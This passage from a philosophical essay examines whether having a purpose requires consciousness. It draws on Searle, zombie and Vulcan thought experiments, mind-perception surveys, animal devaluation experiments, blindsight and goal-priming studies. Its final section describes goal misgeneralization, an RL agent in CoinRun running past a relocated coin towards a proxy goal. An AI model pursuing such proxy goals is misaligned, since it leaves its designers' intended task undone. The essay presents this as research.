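A self-model makes some new purposes possible. A robot cannot aim to keep all four of its legs unless something in it represents them. Once it has a model of its body, a programmer could add a rule that ranks outcomes with four legs above outcomes with three, and the robot might then avoid stairs. Without such a rule, it could accurately represent losing a leg and still have no preference against it.

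## Whether having a purpose requires consciousness

If the four-legged robot preferred to keep all its legs and then broke one, it would presumably feel neither pain nor regret. Some philosophers would say the robot never had a purpose, because a system that could not be conscious has no real thoughts, including thoughts about what it is trying to avoid. Others accept that the robot has a goal but deny that the outcome could matter to it.

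### Searle's Connection Principle

*Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (Searle, 1990) contains the best-known argument that thought requires consciousness. Searle's *Connection Principle* holds that every state with original intentionality must be accessible to consciousness in principle. A sleeping woman still believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, because she could consciously think so if she woke up. The brain processes that regulate her heartbeat could never become conscious thoughts, so Searle doesn't count them as mental.

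Searle argued, with his example of the Chinese room, that running a program isn't enough for understanding. In Lavazza's (2018) retelling in *Human Beings and Robots*, an English speaker sits in a closed room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English manual that tells him which symbols to hand out in reply to those he receives. His answers make perfect sense to a Chinese reader outside, but he understands none of them. Many critics reply that the whole system of man, manual and boxes understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and still not speak the language.

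The Chinese room doesn't show what a mind needs in addition to a program. The argument for the Connection Principle tries to, starting from the fact that people always think about a thing in some particular way. A man may want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, because he has never heard of H₂O. Searle calls this the *aspectual shape* of a mental state. González-Castán (1999), in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*, examines the argument, which in simplified form runs as follows:

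1. Real mental states have intentionality of their own, unlike a lawn that people call thirsty.
2. Every such state has an aspectual shape.
3. Facts about behaviour and nerve cells don't fully determine an aspectual shape.
4. While a mental state is unconscious, nothing is there except nerve cells and their activity.
5. So an unconscious state can have an aspectual shape only because it could become a conscious thought.

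This would count against Dai's robot having a purpose. The commenters disagreed about whether it wants fewer blue things, fewer blue cells in its model or fewer blue readings from its camera. If Searle is right, it doesn't really want any of these, because it can't consciously think of the outcome in any of these ways.

### Objections to the principle

Step 3 is doubtful. Suppose a household robot keeps separate entries for "water" and "H₂O". It goes to the tap when asked for water, but when asked for H₂O, it finds nothing useful under that entry and requests an explanation. Once told that the two are the same, it goes to the tap either way. The entries concern the same liquid but have different effects, and an engineer could discover this without knowing whether the robot was conscious. Searle could reply that the entries are about water only because people interpret them that way. But that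 reply assumes that an unconscious system can't have intentionality of its own, which the argument was supposed to prove.

Hobbs, in *Matter, Levels, and Consciousness*, similarly complains that Searle assumes from the start that there is only matter, such as neurons, and conscious experience. Hobbs says it follows trivially that no deeply unconscious mental rules exist in between, so Searle's careful steps were unnecessary. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, object that Searle never explains what consciousness contributes. They ask why consciousness, rather than relative humidity, should separate original intentionality from the borrowed kind, and they read Searle as simply unable to think of anything else that could.

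The phrase "could become conscious" is also a problem. According to step 4, the woman's belief while she sleeps is only a condition of her nerve cells that would produce a conscious thought if she woke. González-Castán asks why anyone should call that condition a belief. A seed can likewise produce a tree, but nobody calls the seed an unconscious tree.

Fodor and Lepore discuss what happens when a word is on the tip of someone's tongue. The person can't recall the word but guesses its first letter and number of syllables better than chance, so something in him already represents it. When the word comes to mind, it affects his thinking and speech very differently, so the conscious state may be a new state that has replaced the unconscious one. In that case, the unconscious state could never itself have been conscious, although it was about the word.

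These objections support the idea that a robot could have purposes without consciousness less than they seem to. Kriegel points out that Searle makes two claims: that only a being capable of conscious thoughts can have thoughts at all, and that every unconscious thought could itself become conscious. The tip-of-the-tongue case threatens only the second claim, because the person who can't recall the word is conscious. Fodor and Lepore even find it plausible that there couldn't be an "intentional zombie", a creature that has thoughts but can never be conscious. They add that psychologists who study unconscious thought don't need one.

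The same difficulty limits the common reply that unconscious aims already explain much of what people do. Suppose a man keeps forgetting his dental appointments, and his wife suggests that he doesn't want to go. She may be right even if he sincerely denies it. Experiments on unconscious goal pursuit test for the same kind of influence under controlled conditions. But the man is conscious of many other things, and he might eventually admit that his wife was right. His case is therefore good evidence that a purpose can guide someone who is unaware of it, but much weaker evidence that a system could have purposes if it was never aware of anything.

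### Experience as the source of content

Defenders of *phenomenal intentionality* think that experience gives thoughts their content. Someone who looks at a tomato has an experience of something red and round in front of her. Intuitively, that experience alone determines what she seems to see, whatever her history and however anyone interprets her. On this view, it is also natural to say that the woman whom lightning created in a swamp wants tea because she feels like having it, even though she has no past.

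Woodward argues that the main rival theories can't explain how a state gets its content. If content comes only from a state's role within a system, that role will fit several contents equally well, as the torpedo's behaviour fitted several goals. He thinks the deeper problem is that causal relations are not the kind of relation that could make one state be about another.

The complaint about several contents is fair, but experience may not narrow them down any better. If a liquid on some distant planet looked and tasted exactly like water, nothing in a woman's experience of drinking water would make her thought a thought about water rather than about that liquid. The deeper complaint is hard to assess, because a functionalist can ask what experience has that causal relations lack, apart from being more familiar, and the answer isn't clear.

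*Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023), a post on a philosophy blog, makes the most direct objection to the general theory that intentionality depends on consciousness. It calls the theory a nonstarter because much intentionality is unconscious. Defenders usually answer that unconscious beliefs and desires get their content from their connections with conscious ones. If so, a person's unconscious aims can be real, but a machine with no conscious states can't get content for its other states in this way.

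How much the theory rules out depends on how strong a version one accepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality*, a defender can allow that some merely possible intentional states have nothing to do with consciousness. Such a defender could think that an unconscious machine with thoughts is possible, as long as none exists. Bourget (2010), in *Consciousness is underived intentionality*, argues that every possible state with underived intentionality is conscious. On his view, Dai's robot can't represent a goal in its own right unless it is conscious. Someone who accepted this view and found good evidence that the robot's goal wasn't borrowed from people would therefore have to conclude that the robot was conscious.

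### The unconscious duplicate

A philosophical *zombie* is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experience. Philosophers usually discuss zombies to test whether there are any facts beyond the physical ones, but they are also useful for thinking about purpose.

A zombie twin of the woman who decided to spend August in Rome would make all the same arrangements, and if the airline cancelled her flight, she would book a train. Everything that happens in the woman's brain would also happen in the twin's, so one of the twin's states would play the same part in her planning as the woman's intention plays in hers. A functionalist about intentions would count that state as an intention to go to Rome.

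The example doesn't prove the functionalist right, because Searle could accept its only assumption, that the twin's movements and their physical causes are the same as the woman's, and still insist that the twin merely behaves as if she wanted to go. He would then have to say that "She booked the train because she still wanted to get to Rome" is true of the woman and false of her twin, although it predicts equally well what each of them would do if the trains stopped running. On List's principle, that predictive success is provisional grounds for thinking that the twin really wants to go.

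Many functionalists also think that consciousness is a matter of function. They deny that zombies are possible, since anything that worked just like the woman would be conscious too. Even if every zombie had purposes, it would not follow that a robot does. The woman's zombie twin has a whole human brain, while Dai's robot has a grid and a utility function, so the robot would have to qualify through its own inner states.

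### Moral zombies

In *Moral zombies*, Carissa Véliz (2021) compares algorithms to zombies and argues that they can be neither autonomous nor accountable because they lack sentience. In her view, someone has to have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it, so an algorithm that feels nothing lacks the understanding that moral responsibility requires.

This argument mostly concerns moral agency. A robot could plan a route to a bank, force the door and carry out the money, with a represented goal at every stage, and blaming it might still make no sense. Blaming a conscious creature may not make sense either. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) gives the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear is conscious and acts purposefully, but people don't normally hold it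 to moral requirements.

Formosa and colleagues also think that basic agency, the ability to act towards a goal in response to one's surroundings, doesn't require consciousness, since bacteria have it. They think current AI systems lack even basic agency because they work within objectives fixed in advance, not because they lack feeling.

Véliz thinks that beings that don't feel can't value anything, and that an algorithm's "values" are at most items on a list, ranked by a number. This is a fair description of Dai's robot, which subtracts a point for every blue cell. If she is right, the robot may have a goal, but no purpose that matters to it.

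An example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite, supports her. Quinn imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off, though he doesn't want to hear anything and sees nothing good in turning it on. He will cross a room to reach the switch, but it seems odd to call it a misfortune for him if someone has locked the radio in a cupboard. Chris Heathwood concludes that a desire affects how well a person's life goes only if the person is genuinely attracted to the thing, not merely disposed to get it.

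Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that genuine attraction, though it sounds like a feeling, might consist in a desire working normally. On this reading, an agent is attracted to an action if it chose the action by reasoning from its basic goals. A language agent could meet this standard, but so would Dai's robot, since it fires only because it predicts a better score. Yet it is hard to believe that the robot suffers a loss whenever a bucket stays blue.

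Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argue directly against requiring consciousness. They imagine a zombie whose plans succeed, and suppose that this does it no good because it has no experiences. They then give it a single unchanging experience of a blank white visual field. The zombie is now conscious, but its successes don't seem to be any better for it. Replacing the white field with constant mild pleasure makes no difference either. They infer that consciousness isn't an extra condition for having a life that can go well or badly.

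The examples support at least as well the narrower conclusion that consciousness adds nothing when it is unrelated to what the zombie is trying to achieve. The white field and the steady pleasure are both unrelated in this way, whereas a flash of relief on finishing a book would be about the book. The two philosophers partly grant this when they say that whatever consciousness adds must be connected to particular goods.

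Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also use the example of sleep to argue against the view that a being must be conscious for things to go well for it. If a publisher accepts a woman's novel while she is asleep, her life seems to improve before she hears about it. A defender of the requirement can reply that she only needs to be capable of consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that a being might have that capacity and never use it, so things could go well for something that never had an experience, which is an odd result for a view based on the claim that experience is what counts.

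### Vulcans

David Chalmers separates experience from feeling in his book *Reality+* (2022). He imagines creatures he calls Vulcans, after the unemotional people in *Star Trek*. They see, hear and think consciously but have no pleasure, pain or other good or bad feelings.

| | Plans and corrects itself | Has experiences | Has good or bad feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Zombie** | Yes | No | No |
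| **Vulcan** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Ordinary person** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Chalmers supposes that a Vulcan could still have serious aims, such as advancing science or helping other people, and could value them without enjoying success. He thinks it would be monstrous to treat a Vulcan's life as worthless.

Suppose a Vulcan astronomer searches for a certain planet for thirty years and then learns that her instrument was faulty. She understands that her search has failed, but the failure doesn't hurt. One could say that it matters to her because she gave up so much for the search, but her zombie twin would have given up the same things. Anyone who thinks that nothing can matter to a zombie therefore can't give this answer.

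The astronomer is aware of the failure, and her zombie twin is not. But people are aware of many failures that don't matter to them, such as a stranger's failure to catch a bus, so something else has to distinguish the failed search from the missed bus. If it is the search's place in her plans, the zombie's search has that place too. If it is how the failure feels, the astronomer lacks that feeling. Experience without feeling therefore seems to make little difference to whether a purpose matters to someone, and anyone who thinks that a purpose can matter only to a conscious being has better reason to require feeling than to require experience in general. But requiring feeling implies that nothing would matter to Vulcans, which Chalmers would reject.

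He could reply that the astronomer consciously judges her search worthwhile, and that a zombie can't make such a judgement because it has no real thoughts. That reply depends on something like phenomenal intentionality, which has the difficulties already described.

Even if having a purpose required feeling, that wouldn't automatically exclude machines. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that language agents have pleasure if it is a distinctive sensation. But Timothy Schroeder holds that to feel pleasure is to represent one's desires as better satisfied overall than before. An engineer could have a language agent assess how far each action advanced its goals, which would give it something close to pleasure in Schroeder's sense. Many people would doubt the theory for this reason, since even a progress bar represents progress towards a goal in a simple way.

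### What people say in surveys

Most of these arguments rely on judgements about imaginary creatures, and philosophers' judgements may be unusual, so psychologists and philosophers have asked other people for theirs. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007) surveyed more than 2,000 people online about 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Respondents compared the characters two at a time on one of 18 capacities, judging, for example, which was more able to feel pain.

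The answers varied mainly along two dimensions. The researchers called one *experience*, which included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and the other *agency*, which included self-control, memory, planning and thought. Respondents credited Kismet with some agency but hardly any experience. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out that attributing agency to a system doesn't automatically imply that it has subjective experience.

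The survey didn't ask about purpose, and of its two nearest items, planning was grouped under agency and desire under experience. Kara Weisman, Carol Dweck and Ellen Markman (2017) found a similar split in *Rethinking People's Conceptions of Mental Life*, where answers about "working toward a goal" were grouped with answers about remembering and seeing, while "having desires" was grouped with hunger and pain. A researcher studying whether people think a robot has purposes may therefore get different results depending on whether she asks about its goals or its desires.

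In *Intuitions about Consciousness* (2008), Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate how natural sentences about a company sounded. Respondents found it natural to say that a corporation intends to release a product or wants to change its image, but strange to say that it was experiencing great joy or feeling excruciating pain. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people readily ascribe mental states to groups unless those states involve experience. But "the company wants" is an ordinary business phrase, and some respondents may have understood it as shorthand for what the managers want.

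Talk about a robot can't be shorthand for talk about its managers in quite the same way. In *Commonsense Concepts of Phenomenal Consciousness*, Bryce Huebner (2010) described individuals with a human or robotic body and either a human brain or a computer in place of one. He asked people whether each individual believed that triangles have three sides and whether it felt pain when injured. People were about as willing to ascribe the belief to the robot as to the human, but more reluctant to say that an individual with a computer for a brain felt pain.

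Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery's *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2010) found that the reluctance doesn't extend to all experience. They described a simple robot that picked out a red box when told to, and in another version got an electric shock and let go. People without philosophical training tended to say that the robot saw red but not that it felt pain. Philosophers tended to deny both. Sytsma and Machery suggested that ordinary people care about whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant, a quality that Vulcans' experiences lack. People who said the robot saw red may have meant only that it detected the colour.

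Surveys about language models show a similar division. Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming (2025) asked 410 people to rate a language model's mental capacities and then decide whether to take its advice in a task. People who rated it as more intelligent, in abilities such as reasoning and planning, followed its advice more, while those who credited it with more capacity for experience tended to follow it less. Some members of the public attribute more experience to AI than most of Gray's respondents attributed to Kismet. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues (2025) found that one in five American adults surveyed in 2023 believed some AI systems were already sentient.

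The answers also depend on who is asked. Freire and colleagues report that Nicolas Spatola's group showed people examples of humans interacting with robots. East Asian participants who believed that objects have spirits were more likely to attribute thought to the robots, but not emotion. Among Western participants, the same belief was linked to attributing emotion, but not thought.

These studies are evidence about how people use words. Searle claims that we have no notion of original intentionality except in terms of access to consciousness, yet many people seem willing to say that something believes, plans or intends while denying that it feels. He could answer that they are speaking loosely, as they do when they call a lawn thirsty, and researchers usually can't tell from a rating scale whether an answer is literal or figurative.

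Even if people agreed that a machine literally had a purpose, that wouldn't show that it had one. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box, and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, typically as characters who chased, fought and escaped. The shapes had no aims, because the film-makers had moved them into position one frame at a time.

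## Experiments on people and animals

An engineer could reverse the preference in Wei Dai's robot without changing its predictions. Psychologists can do something similar to a rat from outside. They teach it to work for a food, make that food unappealing to it, and see whether it still works for it. This *outcome devaluation* test is the standard way to find out whether an animal's behaviour depends on a represented goal.

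### Spoiling the reward

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. The foods were sugar pellets and grain pellets (Perez and Dickinson, 2019, *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*). The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until the rats refused it. Finally, they brought the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

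For rats that had worked for sugar, the experiment went like this:

| Stage | Experimental group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Pressing earns sugar; grain comes free | Pressing earns sugar; grain comes free |
| Devaluation | Illness follows sugar | Illness follows grain |
| Test | Pressing earns nothing | Pressing earns nothing |
| Result | Fewer presses | More presses |

Pressing the lever had to bring no sugar during the test. If it had, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing led to something unpleasant, and even an automatic response would have weakened. Without sugar, they could only combine two things they had learned at different times, that pressing brought sugar and that sugar was now disgusting. Sluggishness from illness can't explain the difference from the control group, because both groups had been ill. Adams and Dickinson also confirmed afterwards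 that the two aversions were about equally strong.

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for calling an animal's action intentional. The action must depend on the animal's knowledge that it causes the outcome (the *belief criterion*) and on the animal's wanting that outcome (the *desire criterion*). *Actions and Habits* (2018) explains that changing the value of the outcome tests for the desire, and that the belief criterion is met only if the change affects behaviour through the link between action and outcome. "Intentional" requires less here than it does for Bratman, because a rat can meet both criteria without committing itself to a plan. The test therefore detects a represented goal but not an intention in his sense.

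Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that fails the belief criterion. It had learned that a small visual signal came before food, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then arranged for every peck to cancel the food. The signal stopped predicting food, so the pecking died out. Food then followed the signal again, and the bird resumed pecking. It completed two such cycles in 40 trials.

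Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that an animal might reasonably keep believing that an action works if it gets food some of the time. In an experiment they discussed, chicks that approached a food bowl were rewarded about 30% of the time. Heyes and Dickinson replied that this doesn't fit the cycles in the pigeon's pecking. The pigeon got food by *not* pecking, and getting it revived the pecking. If the bird had been pecking because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief.

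They accept that failing the test isn't conclusive, because the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. For example, a rat trained to work for sugar solution while hungry will work differently when thirsty only if it has previously consumed both the solution and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this could wrongly conclude that the rat had no goal.

Neither criterion involves a self. A rat that passes the test must value sugar and represent that pressing brings it, but it needn't represent who does the pressing. Like Robbie the Robot, it only needs its goal to be connected to its own muscles. The test supports the view that a represented goal doesn't require a sense of self, although it doesn't show that rats lack one.

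Consciousness is harder to rule out, because a rat may have to taste the food again before its goal changes. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, review experiments in which rats pressed a lever for sugar solution and then became ill once. The rats later pressed less only if they had tasted the solution again and found it unpleasant. Robert Rescorla found a reduction even without the second taste. Balleine and colleagues then trained rats to pull a chain and press a lever in sequence. After the illness, the rats immediately did less of whichever action came just before the solution, but they did less of the earlier one only if they had tasted the solution again.

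The experiments show that contact with the food matters to the rat's goal, but they leave open whether the rat has to *feel* disgust before it stops working for the solution. In a machine, a taste sensor that lowered a stored value could have the same effect on what the machine did next.

### When a goal turns into a habit

Earlier researchers had tried and failed to show the devaluation effect. Perez and Dickinson attribute these failures to how the earlier researchers rewarded their rats. Adams and Dickinson used a *ratio* schedule, in which every press has the same chance of producing food. The earlier studies used an *interval* schedule, in which food becomes available only after some time has passed, and the next press collects it.

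Perez and Dickinson give formulas for how many rewards *Y* a rat gets if it presses at rate *B*:

ratio schedule: Y = nB

interval schedule: Y = B / (tB + a)

Here *n* is the chance that a press produces food, *t* is the average wait, and *a* is a constant that depends on the experiment. Suppose that one press in ten produces food on the ratio schedule, that the average wait on the interval schedule is half a minute, and that *a* is 1. A rat that doubles its presses from 20 to 40 a minute doubles its food on the ratio schedule, from 2 pellets a minute to 4, but gets only 1.9 instead of 1.8 on the interval schedule. A rat on a ratio schedule therefore gets much better evidence that its pressing affects how much food it gets.

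In 1983, Dickinson and colleagues matched the two schedules, first for the chance that a press would produce food and then for the overall rate of food. In both comparisons, devaluation reduced pressing only in the ratio-trained rats. The other rats kept pressing for food they no longer wanted, so their pressing was a *habit*, or in Dung's terms, under habitual control.

Long practice can have the same result, though repetition alone may not be enough. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reports that when rats can press a lever freely throughout a long session, a habit can form after about 360 rewarded presses. When Bouton's group let rats earn food only during a 30-second tone, pressing was still goal-directed after about 1,054. In further experiments, a habit formed if the rats could earn food during every tone, but not if they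 could earn it during only half. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. He also found that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can turn a habit back into a goal-directed action.

A single rat can show both kinds of control at once. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats with an aversion to their food pressed the lever as much as rats without one, but went to the food tray less often. It makes little sense to ask whether such a rat "has a purpose" without saying which behaviour one means.

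The test has been harder to use with people. A well-known experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues found that extra training made people's responses more habitual, but several later attempts to repeat the finding failed. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) argues that faults in the devaluation procedure may have created the apparent habits. Experimenters can't force participants to eat a snack until they are sick of it, and participants may be embarrassed to eat a lot or may misunderstand the purpose of the task. When its researchers paid people with money instead of snacks, extra training still made no difference.

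*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) examined whether people's trained actions still depend on their beliefs about what those actions cause. For three days, participants learned that pressing a key made a reward more likely. The experimenters then made pressing reduce the chance of a reward. In all three experiments, the participants cut back as much as people with less training did.

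Someone who keeps pressing a button for a snack he no longer wants may be acting from habit or trying to please the experimenter. So stopping is much better evidence of a goal than continuing is of a habit. The same is true of machines, which researchers can test this way if the machines have learned what their actions lead to.

### Acting on what one can't report

Rats can't describe what they are aware of, so most evidence about action without awareness comes from people. In 1988, carbon monoxide poisoning damaged the brain of a woman known as D.F. and left her unable to recognise shapes by sight, a condition called *visual form agnosia*. *Pointing in Visual Periphery* reports that she still sees colour and texture normally.

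David Milner and colleagues showed a woman an upright disc with a large slot in it, which they turned to different angles. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* reports that her descriptions of the slot's angle had little or nothing to do with its real angle. But when they asked her to put a card through the slot, she had no difficulty, and her hand began turning the right way as soon as it moved. In a later version, she couldn't match the angle of a plaque in her hand to the slot's without reaching out, though she put the same plaque through the slot accurately.

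Milner and Melvyn Goodale explained this by proposing that the brain has two visual systems. *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) describes a ventral stream that builds what we consciously see and a dorsal stream that guides movements such as grasping. D.F.'s injury mostly affected the ventral stream.

The division may not be so neat. Scans show that D.F. also has damage in the parietal cortex, which belongs to the dorsal stream. *Sharing the World* (2025) reports another explanation from Thomas Schenk, who found that D.F. could say which of two dots was nearer to her finger but had trouble saying which was nearer to a cross. Her problem may be with judging objects in relation to one another rather than with conscious judgement in general. *Sharing the World* still concludes that information about an object's shape guides her grasp without entering her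 experience.

D.F. is almost the reverse of a machine that only analyses, since she can use the slot's angle to act but can't state it. But she was fully aware of her purpose. She had understood the request, agreed to it and meant to post the card. Her case shows that people can be unaware of the information guiding their actions, but it doesn't show that they can be unaware of their purposes. Nor does her case have any bearing on the self, because nothing suggests that she ever doubted she was the one posting the card.

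A patient known as TN comes closer to having a purpose he wasn't aware of. When he was 52, two strokes 36 days apart destroyed the primary visual cortex on both sides of his brain. In a test described in *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input*, experimenters flashed small white circles at 64 positions on a screen, and he couldn't report any of them. In daily life he walks with a stick, and *Neural correlates of body and face perception following bilateral destruction* adds that he needs somebody to guide him.

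In 2008, Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues asked TN to walk down a corridor without his stick. They had put boxes and other objects in the way but had not asked him to avoid anything, and he walked round them all without help. Researchers call this ability *blindsight*, the use of visual information by people who say that they see nothing. *Unconscious knowledge* considers such detours more interesting than the usual laboratory results, in which patients guess a shape correctly when an experimenter makes them guess.

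He knew that he was walking down the corridor, and most people who walk anywhere want to avoid bumping into things. His steps round the box could have served that general aim, rather than a specific goal of getting past a box he didn't know was there. In that case, only the information about the box was unconscious. The steps could also have been an automatic response that needed no goal, as when someone ducks before noticing a branch.

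Researchers also disagree about how unconscious blindsight is. Some patients report a kind of awareness that isn't visual, and the philosopher Ian Phillips argues that blindsight is poor conscious vision, which patients hesitate to call seeing. Even if TN saw nothing, he was awake, hearing the experimenters and feeling the floor. His case is evidence that a conscious person can navigate using information he isn't aware of. But like the case of the man who kept forgetting his dental appointments, it is weak evidence about a system that is never conscious of anything.

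### Goals that people don't know they have

Experiments on *goal priming* try to give people a purpose they are unaware of. In *The Automated Will* (2001), John Bargh and colleagues gave some people a word-search puzzle that contained words such as "win", "succeed" and "strive", and gave others a puzzle with neutral words. The first group did better on the puzzles that followed. In another experiment, participants made words from letter tiles, and a hidden camera showed that more of the primed people kept working after a voice told them to stop. Bargh and colleagues concluded that the words had activated a goal, which the participants pursued without knowing it.

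The persistence matters to the argument because a word like "win" might just make someone briefly more energetic, as a loud noise would. If people keep going after they are told to stop, it looks more like they have an aim they haven't yet achieved.

In 2013, Christine Harris and colleagues tried twice to repeat the result with achievement words, using 98 people and then 66, and found no effect. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues had already failed to repeat another of Bargh's findings, that words associated with old age make people walk more slowly. In their second experiment, people walked more slowly after such words only when the experimenters expected them to.

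Priming has done better in meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. They usually report *d*, the difference between the primed and unprimed groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Evan Weingarten and colleagues (2016) estimated an average *d* of about 0.35 from 133 studies. Wenhao Dai, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues (2023) combined 351 studies and got 0.37. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen primed person would score higher than a randomly chosen unprimed one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if priming did nothing.

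These averages are reliable only if the underlying studies are sound and unsuccessful studies were published too. In *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, Shanks and Vadillo (2021) re-examined studies in workplaces and similar settings, for which an earlier meta-analysis had reported a moderate to large effect. They corrected the earlier selection of studies, which left 13 studies with 683 participants, and found signs of publication bias among them.

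The 13 studies are small, averaging about 53 people, or 26 in each of two equal groups. If the true effect were 0.37, a study of that size would get a statistically significant result only about a quarter of the time, and only when the observed effect was at least 0.56. If journals published only the significant results, every published effect would be at least 50% larger than the true one.

The same arithmetic weakens the evidence from the failed replications. Harris's larger experiment had about 49 people per group, so it would have missed a true effect of 0.37 more than half the time. Her results are good evidence against a large effect but don't rule out a small one.

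*An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* again finds positive results in the workplace and defends the original conclusion. It acknowledges that many of the experiments were small, but describes the effects in field experiments as "consistent and robust". That consistency is less reassuring if unsuccessful experiments went unpublished, because combining small studies doesn't make up for the missing ones.

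Statistical corrections for missing studies often give different results. *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* combined nine experiments on whether subtle reminders of religion make people share more money. The average effect was 0.21, with a margin of error that included zero. One correction reduced it to 0.09, and another gave −0.45, which would mean that the reminders made people less generous. Van Elk, Matzke and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analyses are no substitute for registered replications*, also got conflicting results from a larger set of studies on religion. One method indicated that the whole effect was due to publication bias, and another indicated that some of it was real. They concluded that only replications registered in advance could settle whether the effect was real.

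The evidence supports at most a small average effect of uncertain size, and it is particularly weak for the original achievement experiments. Even a reliable effect would show less about consciousness than Bargh hoped. His participants had knowingly agreed to solve puzzles and presumably wanted to do well, so the priming words may have strengthened a purpose they already had. They were also conscious adults with an ordinary sense of self, so the experiments have the same limit as TN's case.

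### A hand that acts by itself

People with *anarchic hand syndrome* have a hand that does things they say they didn't mean to do. It usually follows damage to the frontal lobes or to the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain. Sergio Della Sala and colleagues described a woman whose left hand picked up leftover fish bones at dinner and put them in her mouth. *Unraveling the mystery of alien hand syndrome*, a 2025 review, describes a patient who held down their right hand with the left and hid it under a blanket, and a man whose right hand counteracted whatever the left did.

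*The Role of White Matter Disconnection in the Symptoms* describes the movements as smooth and goal-directed but involuntary. According to *Sense of agency in health and disease*, the hand responds to its surroundings and may even respond to spoken commands. The patient recognises the hand as his or her own and experiences other movements as voluntary, but has no sense of having willed this movement or of being able to stop it. One patient said that his hand seemed to anticipate him, making a movement that he only afterwards felt a desire to make.

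The feeling of control can also occur without the movement. Some people paralysed on one side after a stroke don't realise they are paralysed. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* quotes a report on a woman called CR, who insisted that her left arm worked. When asked to move it, she tried for a few seconds and then seemed satisfied with how she had done. So the feeling of doing something doesn't make a movement happen, and it isn't a reliable sign that the movement has happened.

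It is less clear that the anarchic hand has a purpose. The rival explanation is that nearby objects set off well-practised routines in the hand. Frontal damage makes people dependent on their surroundings in other ways too, and some patients compulsively pick up and use whatever tool is in front of them. On this account, a cup triggers grasping and lifting the way a blue patch triggers the laser in Alexander's robot, and the movement looks purposeful because the patient learned the routine by drinking from cups on purpose.

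The devaluation test suggests a way to tell whether these movements are habits. If a patient's hand keeps reaching for a drink, an experimenter could let the patient drink his fill and see whether the hand still reaches. If it does, the reaching is probably a habit. The fish bones already suggest habit, since nobody at the table could have wanted to eat them. The patient whose right hand opposed his left is harder to explain this way, because the right hand would need to respond to whatever the left was doing. But doing the opposite could itself be a fairly simple response.

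If the routines explanation is right, the syndrome shows only that complicated goal-directed behaviour can occur without a represented goal. If it is wrong, and the hand does pursue goals of its own, then a purpose can guide someone's movements even though they disown it. That purpose might still be conscious, because after damage to the corpus callosum one half of the brain might be aware of something that the speaking half isn't. On either explanation, the patients have lost the sense of agency for one limb but kept the rest of the self. They know whose hand it is, and the woman with the fish bones could say "I didn't mean to do that".

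## Tests on artificial systems

Researchers can look for a represented goal in an artificial system much as psychologists use outcome devaluation to look for one in rats. They can move the system's goal, or change what its actions lead to, and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. They can also read and rewrite its inner states, which nobody can do very precisely in a rat. But knowing which states to rewrite is difficult. Wei Dai's imaginary robot has a utility function that an engineer could point to, but most current systems are neural networks. Their makers train them by adjusting millions or billions of connections and never write a goal down.

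### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The network earned a reward only for reaching a coin, which during training always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the character often ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

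The assigned purpose was to collect the coin, but doing so had earned the same reward as reaching the end in every training level, so the rewards didn't favour either. Scheffler had raised this difficulty about the torpedo, whose behaviour fitted several goals at once. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels, the network became much more likely to go for the coin.

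The original network's behaviour does not establish that it had the goal of reaching the end. A network that had only learned to keep moving right and jump over obstacles would have behaved identically, and its running would have been closer to a habit. Levels that ended on the left would help to distinguish the two possibilities. The experiment does show that a network can keep all its skill while its behaviour tends towards something other than its assigned purpose.

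### Separating skill from goals

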